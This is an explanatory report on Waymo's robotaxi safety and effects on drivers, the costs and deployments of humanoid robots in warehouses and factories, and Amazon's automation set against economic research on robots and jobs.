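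Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, up from just over 220 million in March (Quartz, 2026). At that pace, they would cover another 300 million in about a year and a half. A large fleet can therefore gather in months the safety evidence that a small one would need a decade to collect, but a company has to put many cars on the road before it has that evidence. Waymo addressed this problem by starting with safety drivers and small service areas, and by testing its software in simulation. The evidence is also never quite complete, because each update changes the software that drives the cars. Waymo combines the miles from all versions.

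### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a difference in deaths alone. For less severe outcomes, it compares its cars with human drivers in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas. The human rates come from police reports and traffic data, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. The rate for injury crashes also allows for the third or so that people don't report. The counts below are calculated from the company's percentages for 271.3 million miles.

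| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or a death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |

Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes were rear-end collisions, and the robotaxi was probably the vehicle in front in most of them. *Rise of the machines*, the full IIHS study, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human-driven cars did, but were rear-ended only 40 percent less often.

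The IIHS study, an outside check on Waymo's results, covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial bumps in those years, so the researchers counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower for these crashes and 81 percent lower for injury crashes.

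The reduction in all police-reportable crashes ranged from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the study had few miles of data, the rate was 4 percent higher. The researchers also had to judge from written descriptions which crashes a person would have reported. Still, the study's result for injuries almost exactly matches Waymo's, though both rely on the company's crash reports and mileage.

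Neither result shows Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive professional driver, because the human figures include people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, and its five areas get little snow. Its cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, so fewer people can get hurt. But empty cars can't explain most of the difference, since airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.

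### The people who help driverless cars

When a Waymo car can't make sense of a scene, it can request information from a remote worker. The worker answers a question or suggests a route, and the car still does the driving. Waymo says this is part of why it has been able to expand safely. The car doesn't have to resolve every rare situation by itself, as long as it can detect when it is unsure and wait safely for an answer.

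Remote assistance works only if few cars need it at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. So many Waymo cars asked for help that answers came slowly, and some cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service.

Robotaxis need people to clean, charge and repair them. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) cites research suggesting that they move work into other roles as well as removing the driver. Drivers also do more than drive, such as helping passengers with wheelchairs or heavy luggage. Researcher Leah Kaplan says in GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) that it is "easy to forget" what else drivers provided.

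### What has happened to drivers' work and pay

Robotaxis now have a substantial share of the ride-hailing market in a few cities. The research company YipitData estimates that they take 15 percent of spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16 percent in Phoenix, as Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*.

The measured effect on drivers is smaller. Gridwise Analytics (2026), which tracks the earnings of Uber and Lyft drivers, found that drivers' trips per hour fell by 5.3 percent in five robotaxi cities and by 2.6 percent nationwide, so robotaxis might account for a loss of about 3 percent. In earlier Gridwise figures, reported in The Rideshare Guy's *Data Shows Robotaxis Are Already Cutting Into Driver Pay*, hourly pay fell by 3.8 to 6.9 percent in a year in four robotaxi cities and rose by 1 percent in places without robotaxis.

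Trips per hour could understate the harm to drivers, because if some quit, those who remain may stay almost as busy. Similarly, freelance writers who stayed on Upwork lost less work than the market as a whole. Drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise data in Tidmarsh (2026), *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*.

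Uber and Lyft may also have absorbed some of the loss. In robotaxi cities, the share of fares they keep fell by 17.6 percent over two years, while it rose by 6.9 percent nationwide, according to Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*. Bonus pay per trip nearly tripled in those cities but rose by only 41 percent nationwide. The platforms may be paying more to keep their drivers, although Gridwise warns that its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in each city.

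Other evidence suggests that many Waymo rides don't replace trips with human drivers. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) found that Uber trips fell at nearly the same rate among people who had started using Waymo as among those who hadn't. The Waymo users took 11 percent more rides in total. There were only 268 of them, all unusually heavy users, so the result may not hold for ordinary passengers.

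Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026) reports that a drivers' union in Atlanta blames Waymo for lower incomes, but has only anecdotes and screenshots of earnings as evidence and accepts that fuel and insurance costs could also play a role. On balance, robotaxis have probably reduced drivers' earnings by a few percent in the cities where they are most common. This happened without layoffs because drivers are mostly self-employed and get fewer requests instead.

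### Whether manual robots will take as long

Robots that do manual work have a good chance of getting from demonstration to service faster than robotaxis did, because most of their mistakes do little harm. A flawless run of 3,000 towels would show 99.9 percent reliability, and Dyna's system at Monster Laundry folds that many in less than a day and a half. A robot can also be useful before it is very reliable. A car that handles 99 percent of a journey still needs a driver on board, whereas a robot that folds 99 percent of the towels saves nearly all the work.

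Robot makers also have better software to start from than Google did in 2009, before the leap in computer vision of 2012 and 2013. They can now use a pretrained model that recognizes most household objects and needs perhaps an hour of robot data to learn a task. Waymo took 11 years to open in its first city and six more years to reach 14 cities, which suggests that later steps can be much quicker than the first.

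On the other hand, driving is essentially one task. A self-driving car controls its steering, speed and brakes, mainly to avoid touching anything. A household robot has to touch things all day with the right force, and each new chore can go wrong in different ways. Waymo could also start with ordinary cars, which manufacturers had spent a century making durable, but nobody yet makes a robot hand that has proved as durable.

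Some mistakes in manual work are dangerous too, and proving that they are rare is as hard as it was for cars. Suppose regulators wanted evidence that a home robot seriously injures someone less than once in 10 million working hours. By the rule of three, its maker would need 30 million hours without such an injury. A thousand robots working two hours a day would take 41 years to reach that total, while 100,000 would take five months. Like Waymo, the maker would need a large fleet to prove that its robots were safe.

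A robot arm that folds towels or packs boxes away from people will therefore probably take less time to get from demonstration to service than robotaxis did. The robotaxi timetable is a more realistic guide for a humanoid that works unsupervised around children or helps a frail person out of bed, though the humanoid may take even longer because it has many more tasks to learn.

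## Humanoids in factories and warehouses: what they do and what an hour costs

Factories and warehouses are easier places for humanoids to start than homes or streets, because a company can give each robot a single job and keep the public away. Humanoids have done paid work there since 2024, but usually a few at a time, and mostly simple carrying and loading.

### The jobs they have

Nearly all the published results come from the robots' makers or their customers. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investment newsletter, is the source for the robot counts, tote total and accuracy given below for Agility's Digit, and for the results for PIABOT's G2. China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) describes AgiBot's trial, and the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026) reports the tests of Apptronik's Apollo. Figure, Google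 DeepMind and the battery maker CATL announced their own results.

| Robot | Workplace and task | Scale | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 | BMW, South Carolina: load metal parts for welding | 11 months, about 1,250 hours | Over 90,000 parts |
| Humanoid running Google DeepMind's models | Mercedes-Benz: pick and pack car parts | Proof of concept, November 2026 | 96% success |
| Digit | GXO warehouse, Georgia: move plastic boxes (totes) onto a conveyor | 3 robots; in service since mid-2024 | Over 100,000 totes, about 98% accuracy |
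| Digit | Schaeffler, US: carry baskets of parts from a press to a conveyor | 3 robots according to Schaeffler, 8 according to Agility | About a minute per trip |
| Apollo | Warehouse tests, such as gathering items into kits | Tests only | 96% of a person's output |
| AgiBot | Longcheer, Nanchang: load, unload and move tablet computers | 8 robots, 6 days | Accurate to within 1 mm |
| PIABOT G2 | Seat-belt components | 8-hour trial | 2,283 tasks without an error |
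| Xiaomo | CATL, Luoyang: plug test connectors into battery packs | In use since December 2025 | 99% success |

The G2 trial is the best evidence of reliability, though it lasted only one working day. Its 2,283 successes in a row support a failure rate below about 0.13 percent, by the rule of three. The robot cut the time per component from 18 seconds to 12.9. At the Mercedes success rate of 96 percent, a robot that handled one part a minute would fail more than twice an hour, so someone would have to stay close to the line.

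AgiBot's 100 percent success rate at Longcheer covers only one part of the job, telling good tablets from faulty ones. The company's setup times are more informative. China Daily reports that the first workstation took about four months to go live and that each copy then took one to two weeks. Copying a workstation is therefore much faster than setting up the first one, but still far slower than giving someone access to ChatGPT.

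Reported speeds vary widely. UBTECH, whose humanoids several Chinese carmakers have tried, told the *Financial Times* early in 2026 that its robots were only 30 to 50 percent as productive as a person, and only at certain jobs such as stacking boxes. Apollo's 96 percent comes from tests rather than daily work. According to Nexithon Technologies, no company publishes how many totes a humanoid moves per hour, how many hours each robot works or how often a person has to help.

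### What Agility's accounts show

Agility has had to disclose more than its rivals because it listed on Nasdaq on November 5, 2026, raising about $465 million, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*. In 2025 it had $1.8 million in sales and a $140 million operating loss, according to Crowe (2026) in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*. Nearly two-thirds of those sales were to related parties, including an investor that bought five robots, as the venture investor Sankar (2026) points out in *Agility Robotics*.

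In the first half of 2026, Agility had revenue of $174,362 and sold no robots. It plans to rent out its next model, Digit 5, for $8,500 a month. At that price, its revenue for the half-year would cover the rent on only three or four robots for those six months. But Agility had robots at nine customer sites, so some customers must have been paying far less than that, or nothing.

Digit's output at GXO, a logistics company, is also small. The Chinese technology site 钛媒体, in *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026), calculates that the 100,000 totes took about 510 days, or 196 a day, roughly what one worker moves in a shift. If three robots shared the work throughout, each moved about 65 totes a day, which would take little more than an hour at Schaeffler's pace of one trip a minute. The average includes weekends and the early months, but the robots were evidently idle or waiting most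 of the time. At 98 percent accuracy, 196 totes a day means only about four mistakes, so reliability isn't what holds Digit back at this site.

GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, said in August that the company had run 45 humanoid pilots without yet earning a return, and that he expected one to take a few more years. GXO nevertheless ordered Digits for two more warehouses (Peachey, 2026, *Humanoid robot deployment expands to two more GXO warehouses*). It also signed a letter of intent for up to 1,000 Apollos over four years, conditional on successful trials (Robotics & Automation News, 2026, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*). 钛媒体 suggests that GXO is paying to gain experience before the robots get cheaper and more capable, which fits its behaviour better than the idea that they already save it money.

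Agility's largest order calls for similar caution. A single customer, which is also a related party, has agreed to rent 1,000 Digit 5 robots for three years for more than $300 million. The robots must first meet agreed targets for each job, and the customer receives rights to buy Agility shares as the robots enter service. By November, Agility had built about ten Digit 5 robots.

### Robots on show and robots gathering data

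Many humanoids do no productive work. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 and that only a few thousand are working. Most of the others were for entertainment. Helen Fang of the bank HSBC estimates that factories account for about 50 percent of demand in China in 2026, government and private programmes for 30 percent, and exhibitions and demonstrations for 20 percent. Nexithon Technologies cites both estimates.

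Zhou's and Fang's figures cover different years and places, but they could both be right even for the same robots, because a humanoid in a factory may be there for a trial or to record training data. Several of UBTECH's large orders in late 2025 came from centres that collect such data by teleoperation. This work is useful to the robot's maker, but it requires a human operator and doesn't replace any workers.

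Hours of work matter more for displacement than the number of robots. Agility's robots had logged more than 65,000 hours at customer sites by May 2026. At 2,000 hours a year for a full-time job, that equals about 33 years of one person's work if the robots work at human speed, or 11 years if they work at a third of that speed. Agility has been accumulating those hours since at least 2024.

### The cost of an hour

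A robot's cost can be compared with a wage by working out the cost of a human-equivalent hour, meaning the amount of work a person does in an hour:

C = (F/H + w/k) / v

F is the robot's yearly cost, H is the hours it works in a year, and v is its speed relative to a person. If a remote supervisor earns w an hour and watches k robots, each robot's share of the wage is w/k.

Suppose a robot works 6,000 hours a year at a third of human speed, so it does as much as a person would in 2,000 hours. Spread over three years, the price of a $130,000 machine would come to about $22 per human-equivalent hour, and that of a $20,000 machine to about $3. A supervisor paid $20 an hour would add $12 per human-equivalent hour when watching five robots, or $3 when watching twenty.

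The $3 figure leaves out maintenance. Agility expects to spend $15,000 a year on software and maintenance for each Digit. At 2,000 human-equivalent hours a year, that adds $7.50 an hour, more than twice the hourly purchase cost of the $20,000 machine. A simpler robot might need less maintenance, but a light one built for homes might wear out long before 18,000 hours of work.

Agility's own prices give a more realistic estimate. Renting a Digit 5 for three years costs $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 installation fee, or about $110,000 a year. The rent includes software and maintenance. Without a supervisor, a human-equivalent hour would cost:

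| Digit's speed | 2,000 hours a year | 4,000 hours a year | 6,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of a person's | $166 | $83 | $55 |
| Two-thirds of a person's | $83 | $41 | $28 |
| Equal to a person's | $55 | $28 | $18 |

Sankar puts the full cost of an American warehouse worker at $24 to $28 an hour, including benefits or agency fees, while Agility uses $30.50. Digit is clearly cheaper only if it matches a person's speed and works 6,000 hours a year, or more than 16 hours every day. Sankar calculates that Digit breaks even at 300 to 350 hours a month, about two shifts, assuming it works as fast as a person. At a third of that speed, it would need at least 900 hours a month to break even, but a month has only about 730.

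Buying the robot is cheaper than renting only if it lasts more than three years. The purchase price is about $200,000, plus $20,000 for installation and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Over three years the total is $328,000, almost the same as renting. Over the five-year life that Agility assumes, the average cost is $80,000 a year, or $40 per human-equivalent hour if the robot works 6,000 hours a year at a third of human speed. But in 2025 Agility wrote $2.8 million off the value of its equipment, most of which is robots at customer sites. Sankar takes this as a sign that older Digits are going out of use early.

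Few humanoids work long hours yet. Even if a single Figure robot did all 1,250 hours at BMW, it worked at a rate of only about 1,400 hours a year. 钛媒体 estimates 720 to 2,400 hours a year for each Digit, though it had to guess how many robots were at each site. Batteries will soon be less of a constraint. Allowing for charging, Digit 4 can work about 16 hours a day, and Digit 5 should manage almost 22, because it runs for 90 minutes and then charges for nine minutes. It is harder to find 22 hours of suitable work a day in one building.

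Speed may be easier to improve. In Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, a humanoid learned to sort packages from eight hours of carefully chosen demonstrations. When engineers played its movements 50 percent faster, it sorted packages faster than the people who had taught it by teleoperation. At higher speeds, its movements became so imprecise that throughput fell. However, teleoperators are slow, so the robot may still have been slower than a person using their own hands.

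Hardware should get cheaper too. Agility says the parts for each Digit 5 cost about $150,000, and expects this to fall to $75,000 when it builds 1,000 robots a year and to $30,000 at 10,000. With installation and servicing included, Agility's five-year cost per robot would fall from $240,000 to $120,000, or from $24 to $12 per human-equivalent hour if the robot works 6,000 hours a year at a third of human speed. Those figures leave out profit and research, but they suggest that a slow humanoid could eventually undercut American wages if its owner kept it busy. Getting there depends on customers ordering more robots, which they have little reason to do while the robots are slow and expensive.

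### Is the human shape worth paying for?

NVIDIA, which has invested in Agility, makes the usual argument for humanoids, that remodelling a warehouse for fixed machines is slow and costly. Sacra's *Humanoids Enable Brownfield Retrofits* adds that a humanoid can use existing aisles, stairs and ramps, so installing one should be more like adding a worker than rebuilding a production line. AgiBot's four months at its first workstation suggest that installation isn't yet that easy.

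A humanoid could also be worth more if it changed jobs during the day, perhaps unloading pallets in the morning, carrying totes in the afternoon and tending a machine at night. For illustration, suppose a fixed robot arm costs $150,000 to buy and install and lasts ten years, or $15,000 a year. If it has 6,000 hours of work a year, it costs $2.50 an hour, and a humanoid can't compete on cost. If the job takes only 500 hours a year, the arm costs $30 an hour. A rented Digit costs about as much a year as seven of these arms, so even if it worked as fast as they did, it would have to do at least eight such part-time jobs to cost less.

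No published deployment comes close to that. At GXO's site in Georgia, Digit lifts totes from mobile robots and puts them on conveyors, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). A fixed arm might move totes between the two machines just as well. GXO plans to install arms, sorting equipment and mobile robots for pallets across its main US sites from early 2027.

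Factories and warehouses have already automated much of the work that suits specialised machines. *The jagged frontier gets a body* (Asséo, 2026) notes that China alone installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025. The jobs left for humanoids are often too varied, too brief or too awkward to justify a dedicated machine. 钛媒体 argues that humanoids are worth more in places arranged for people than in places already rearranged for machines. It reports that Amazon, whose warehouses are among the most automated, has ended its pilots of the humanoid robot Digit.

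Legs are the most questionable part of the design. They help on stairs, but most factory and warehouse floors are flat, and wheels are cheaper, use less energy and don't need to balance. Two arms on a wheeled base would keep most of the flexibility. Agility's Digit has birdlike legs and claw-like grippers, and co-founder Jonathan Hurst says the company never set out to make a machine that looks like a person, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*. Kelleher wants better hands more than athletic robots, according to Brady (2026) in *GXO CEO*. A specialised machine is the better choice for a single job that fills the day, so the human shape will be worth its price only if humanoids prove able to switch between many jobs.

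### Safety rules for working beside people

Industrial robots are large and fast, so factories usually fence them off. ISO's safety standards allow a robot to share space with people if it limits its force so that a collision won't injure anyone, or if it detects people and stops before they can reach it. Limiting force is difficult for a machine like Digit, which weighs about 65 kg and could fall on someone while carrying a heavy tote.

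Keeping a safe distance takes a lot of space. In simplified form, the distance is

d = h(r + s) + b

where h is a person's walking speed, r is the robot's reaction time, s is the time it takes to stop and b is how far it moves before it does. The standards assume that people walk at 1.6 metres a second. If the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, needs 1.5 seconds to stop safely and travels 0.85 metres in that time, it must begin to stop when a person is about 3.4 metres away.

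If people in a busy aisle came that close 20 times an hour and each interruption lasted 30 seconds, the robot would lose ten minutes of every hour, and its work would cost 20 percent more. A fence prevents the interruptions, but it takes up floor space and stops the robot from moving freely between jobs, which is the main reason to buy a humanoid.

An emergency stop is also harder to design for a robot on two legs, which may fall when it loses power. Digit 4 has a Category 1 stop, which brings the robot to a controlled halt before cutting power, according to MHL News' *Humanoid Warehouse Robot*. When Digit 5 meets a safety problem it doesn't understand, it should put down its load and squat, according to Black (2026) in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*.

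Regulators and customers have had no agreed way to judge whether such measures are enough. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that safety standards covered stationary robots but not robots that must balance. ISO has been drafting a standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1. Meanwhile, Schaeffler has kept Digit behind a clear plastic barrier.

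Hurst says upcoming versions of Digit will be able to work alongside people. Agility first planned to send Digit 5 to customers in December 2026, according to eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*. Agility now expects early customers to receive the robot in the first half of 2027 and general sales to start at the end of 2027 or early in 2028.

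## Amazon's warehouses and the evidence on robots and jobs

Too few humanoid robots do paid work to have affected employment, but Amazon has been adding simpler robots to its warehouses for 14 years. It began in 2012 by buying the robot maker Kiva for $775 million, according to a *New York Times* investigation reposted by apicciano in *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*. Kiva's machines, which look like large hockey pucks, carry shelves of goods to workers who used to walk miles a day to reach them.

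### A million robots and 1.5 million employees

Amazon had 15,000 of these robots in 2014 and more than 200,000 in 2019, according to Fortune (2019). In June 2025 it announced its millionth robot, counting all types. The employee numbers below come from the company's annual reports, and 凤凰网's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026) gives the latest.

| Year | Robots | Employees worldwide | Robots per 100 employees |
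|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 15,000 | 154,100 | 10 |
| 2019 | Over 200,000 | 798,000 | 25 |
| 2025 | Over 1 million | Over 1.5 million | About 65 |

For years Amazon quickly added both robots and people, but its workforce then stopped growing. The company had about 1.6 million employees at the end of 2021 and slightly fewer three years later, although it kept adding robots. Robots may explain part of this, but Amazon had also hired heavily during the pandemic and needed fewer new people afterwards. The totals include office and shop staff but not the contract drivers who deliver many of the parcels.

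Packages shipped per employee, a popular measure of Amazon's productivity, is badly misleading because most of its rise must come from Amazon taking over deliveries that other carriers used to make. A *Wall Street Journal* analysis found that the figure rose 22-fold, from 175 in 2015 to 3,870 in 2024, as The Washington Times (2025) reports. The count includes only packages that Amazon "ships itself", according to the *Journal* article's exact wording, as reposted by Low (2025). Amazon had about 230,000 employees in 2015, so 175 each comes to roughly 40 million packages, but its warehouses sent out more than a billion items that year for outside sellers alone.

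The same analysis found that the average number of employees per site fell from 1,000 in 2020 to 670 in 2024. This is better evidence of labour saving, but Del Rey (2025) points out in *Amazon’s layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question* that Amazon has also opened many small delivery depots, which need fewer people with or without robots.

Amazon's robotic warehouses had 40 percent fewer severe injuries than its traditional ones, but 77 percent more minor injuries of the kind that repetitive movement causes, according to an April 2025 study in the *ILR Review* summarized by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. On Reddit, workers described the robotic sites as easier on the body but more mentally tiring, because the work was faster and more repetitive.

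The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of trade unions, found higher overall injury rates at robotic sites between 2017 and 2020. This and the study's results can both be true, because minor injuries can rise by more than severe ones fall. If a traditional warehouse had four severe and four minor injuries per 100 workers, the study's percentages would imply about 2.4 severe and 7.1 minor injuries at a robotic one, raising the total from 8 to about 9.5.

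### What Vulcan can do

Kiva's robots reduced the walking workers had to do, but people still handled the goods. Vulcan, which Amazon introduced in May 2025, does some of that handling. It puts goods into crowded fabric shelves and takes them out, using force sensors to measure how hard it is pushing. Amazon says Vulcan can handle about 75 percent of the types of item in its warehouses. At the first two sites, in Spokane and Hamburg, it worked mainly on the top shelves, which people need a stepladder to reach, and on those just above the floor.

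*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes the robot that fills the shelves. A person checks each item and places it on a conveyor. Cameras estimate the free space in each compartment, and software matches the compartment with one of up to 32 waiting items. One machine pulls aside the elastic bands that hold the goods in. A second pushes the existing items over with a thin metal plank, then feeds in the new item from two paddles fitted with small conveyor belts.

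The robot succeeded in 85.9 percent of 100,000 attempts to stow items at a working warehouse. In another 9.3 percent it failed harmlessly, keeping hold of the item so it could go back in the queue. It dropped something in 3.8 percent and damaged something in 0.24 percent. In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor stowed 243.

A robot can be useful long before it succeeds 99 percent of the time, because two-thirds of its failures do no harm and waste only about 19 seconds each. Dropped items matter more, because at that speed each robot drops about ten an hour and someone has to pick them up.

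One person can feed three of these robots, which together stow 672 items an hour, or 2.8 times as many as a person working by hand. Amazon's workers stow more than 14 billion items a year. At the manual rate of 243 an hour, that takes about 58 million hours, or 29,000 full-time jobs. If the robots handled 80 percent of the items, which is the design goal, they would reduce the number of jobs by about 15,000, before adding back the technicians and the people who pick things up. That is only about 1 percent of Amazon's workforce, even though stowing is one of the most common warehouse jobs. To cut hundreds of thousands of jobs, Amazon would have to automate many different tasks.

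Amazon's robot projects don't always succeed. In October 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a set of robot arms that combined three workstations in one. Amazon had developed it in just over a year, compared with three or more for earlier systems. By late February 2026 the company had stopped using it, though it said it would keep the underlying technology. BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amazon unveiled a mobile robot that responds to conversational instructions, as part of a €10 billion investment in its European warehouses.

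### The plan to avoid hiring 600,000 people

In October 2025 the *Times* published details from internal Amazon documents. The automation team expected robots to eliminate the need for more than 160,000 US hires by 2027. Executives had told the board they hoped to keep the US workforce from growing even though they expected to sell twice as many products by 2033, which would avoid more than 600,000 hires. The robotics team's ultimate goal was to automate 75 percent of operations.

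The team expected to save about 30 cents on each item, and $12.6 billion in total from 2025 to 2027. These figures roughly agree, since Amazon says it delivers over 13 billion items a year, and saving 30 cents on each would come to about $4 billion a year.

Amazon modeled the plan on a warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, that has about a thousand robots. In 2024 the warehouse employed a quarter fewer people than it would have without automation, and Amazon expected the reduction to reach about half in 2026. The company planned to copy the design at about 40 sites by the end of 2027. At an older warehouse in Stone Mountain, Georgia, which had about 4,000 workers, it expected to process 10 percent more items with as many as 1,200 fewer people.

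Amazon replied that the documents reflected the view of one group within the company. Its spokeswoman told The Verge that they "paint an incomplete and misleading picture", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Explores Robotics Path That May Sideline 600,000 Jobs*. Udit Madan, who runs Amazon's worldwide operations, said the company had long used savings from automation to create jobs elsewhere, such as at rural delivery depots.

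Tye Brady, chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, had gone further a few months earlier. Del Rey asked him whether a warehouse with 1,000 employees might have fewer as Vulcan and other robots took on more work. "Not less," Brady said. He expected more robots to bring more orders, and therefore more errors and unusual cases for people to handle. The Stone Mountain projection, which is more specific and which Amazon wrote for its own use, contradicts him for at least one site. But it is still a forecast, and Amazon says some converted warehouses will end up with more employees.

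Amazon planned to shrink Stone Mountain's workforce without layoffs, by not replacing people who left. This can be quick in warehouse work. If half the staff left each year, 1,200 of the 4,000 would be gone in about seven months. The people who lose out are hard to count because they never worked there. The *Times* found a 28-year-old man living nearby who had passed Amazon's first screening but hadn't seen a job listing at the warehouse for five months.

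A year later, Amazon planned to hire more than 300,000 people for the 2026 holidays, a record and 20 percent more than in 2025, according to *Amazon plans record 300k holiday hires* (Bishop, 2026). This is evidence against a sudden collapse in jobs, but it is consistent with the plan, because the documents also predicted that Stone Mountain would rely more on temporary workers. Jacobin's *A Sober Look at Amazon's Automation Drive* (2025), written from a left-wing perspective, similarly predicts tighter surveillance and less secure work rather than mass unemployment.

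Stenlund (2026), in *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv*, summarizes a Business Insider visit to a warehouse in Tracy, California, where hundreds of robots move goods, sort parcels and shift carts. Staff there now spend more of their time on monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting.

### How automation removes and adds jobs

Economists usually separate three effects of automation on jobs. A machine takes over tasks that people did, which reduces the need for labour. It also lowers costs, so prices may fall and customers may buy more, which may increase the amount of work left for people. It can also create new tasks, such as repairing the machine.

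Suppose a warehouse ships 10,000 parcels a day and each takes three minutes of human work, or 500 hours in all. Robots then cut the work per parcel to two minutes. Whether employment rises or falls depends on how much orders grow. If cheaper, faster delivery doubles orders to 20,000, the warehouse needs about 667 hours of work, so employment rises by a third. If orders grow only to 12,000, it needs 400 hours and employment falls by a fifth.

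In general, if automation cuts the labour per parcel by a share s, employment grows only if output rises by more than

s / (1 − s)

At Stone Mountain, 2,800 people would process 10 percent more items than 4,000 did, so the warehouse would need about 36 percent fewer workers per item. Output would have to grow by 57 percent to keep all 4,000 jobs, but Amazon expected it to grow by 10 percent.

Lower prices alone seldom produce that much growth. Thirty cents off a $20 item is a saving of 1.5 percent, and not many people will buy twice as much for that. Amazon's sales grew so fast mainly because shopping moved online. Its hiring between 2014 and 2021 doesn't show that robots create jobs in the economy as a whole, since some of those jobs replaced work in other companies' shops and warehouses. Customers who save money do spend it on other things, which supports jobs elsewhere, but those jobs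 are hard to trace back to robots.

Amazon's robots create some new work, but less than the company's publicity suggests. Shreveport has more than 160 robotics technicians, who earn at least $24.45 an hour, while ordinary workers start at $19.50. Amazon says the site needs 30 percent more maintenance and engineering staff because of its robots. If the 160 technicians are that staff, the robots added about 37 technical jobs. Shreveport has about 2,000 employees, a quarter fewer than it would otherwise need, which means roughly 670 jobs avoided, or 18 for every technical job added. Counting the people who design and build the robots would narrow the gap, but probably not close it.

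### Studies of industrial robots

The best-known American study, Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020), compared 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. A factory might buy robots when business is booming or when it is struggling, so a simple comparison would be unreliable. Acemoglu and Restrepo instead predicted each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and how quickly the same industries had adopted robots in Europe. Detroit, for example, was highly exposed because carmakers everywhere were buying robots.

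Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the national share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages by 0.42 percent. Within the affected area, the loss was about six jobs per robot. The national loss is smaller because people elsewhere benefit from cheaper goods, but the researchers had to calculate that benefit with an economic model, so it is less certain than the local comparison.

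*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) used a similar method for Germany from 1994 to 2014 and found no loss of total employment. Robots reduced manufacturing jobs, by about two per robot in an early version of the study, but growth in services made up for the loss. Germany had several times as many robots per worker as the United States, so a shortage of robots can't explain the milder result.

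The German researchers also tracked individual careers. Workers already in the exposed factories were more likely to stay with their employer, often in a different role, but the factories hired fewer young people. Amazon's plan for Stone Mountain and the fall in hiring of young Americans in jobs exposed to AI follow the same pattern.

German institutions probably explain part of the difference. Unions and works councils there often accept lower pay rises in return for job security, and apprenticeships make it easier to retrain a welder as a machine technician. Germany also exports many of the cars its robots help to build, and makes robots itself, so it keeps more of the work that higher output creates.

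Studies of individual companies tend to show better results for jobs. In *Robots and Firms* (2021), Koch, Manuylov and Smolka found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots raised their output by 20 to 25 percent within four years and employed about 10 percent more people. But companies that didn't adopt robots lost jobs as competitors took their customers. A study of only the adopters, or only Amazon, therefore counts the jobs gained but misses many of those lost.

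The more recent *Robots vs. Workers* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025) combined 644 estimates of robots' effect on employment from 33 studies. It found that journals had favoured results showing job losses, and that the average effect was close to zero after correcting for this. That is reassuring about the past, but an average near zero could also result from large losses in one place, such as Michigan, and equal gains in another, such as Bavaria.

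### Why general-purpose robots could be different

Nearly all this evidence concerns machines that do one job in a factory. When a welding robot replaced a welder, the welder could look for work in a warehouse, a kitchen or a care home, where no robot could compete. The German result depends on such alternatives, because new service jobs made up for those lost in manufacturing. A general-purpose robot could enter the factory, the warehouse and the kitchen within a few years of one another, leaving displaced workers with fewer places to go.

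A more versatile robot could also take over the new tasks that automation creates. People at Amazon now feed Vulcan, pick up what it drops, clear jams and handle awkward items. Brady's case for stable employment depends on such work. People do it because today's robots have a narrow range of skills, but companies such as Physical Intelligence and Figure want their robots to do this kind of varied handling. If automation removes 100 hours of work and creates 30 hours of new manual tasks, the net loss is 70 hours. If robots also do two-thirds of the new tasks, the net loss is 90 hours.

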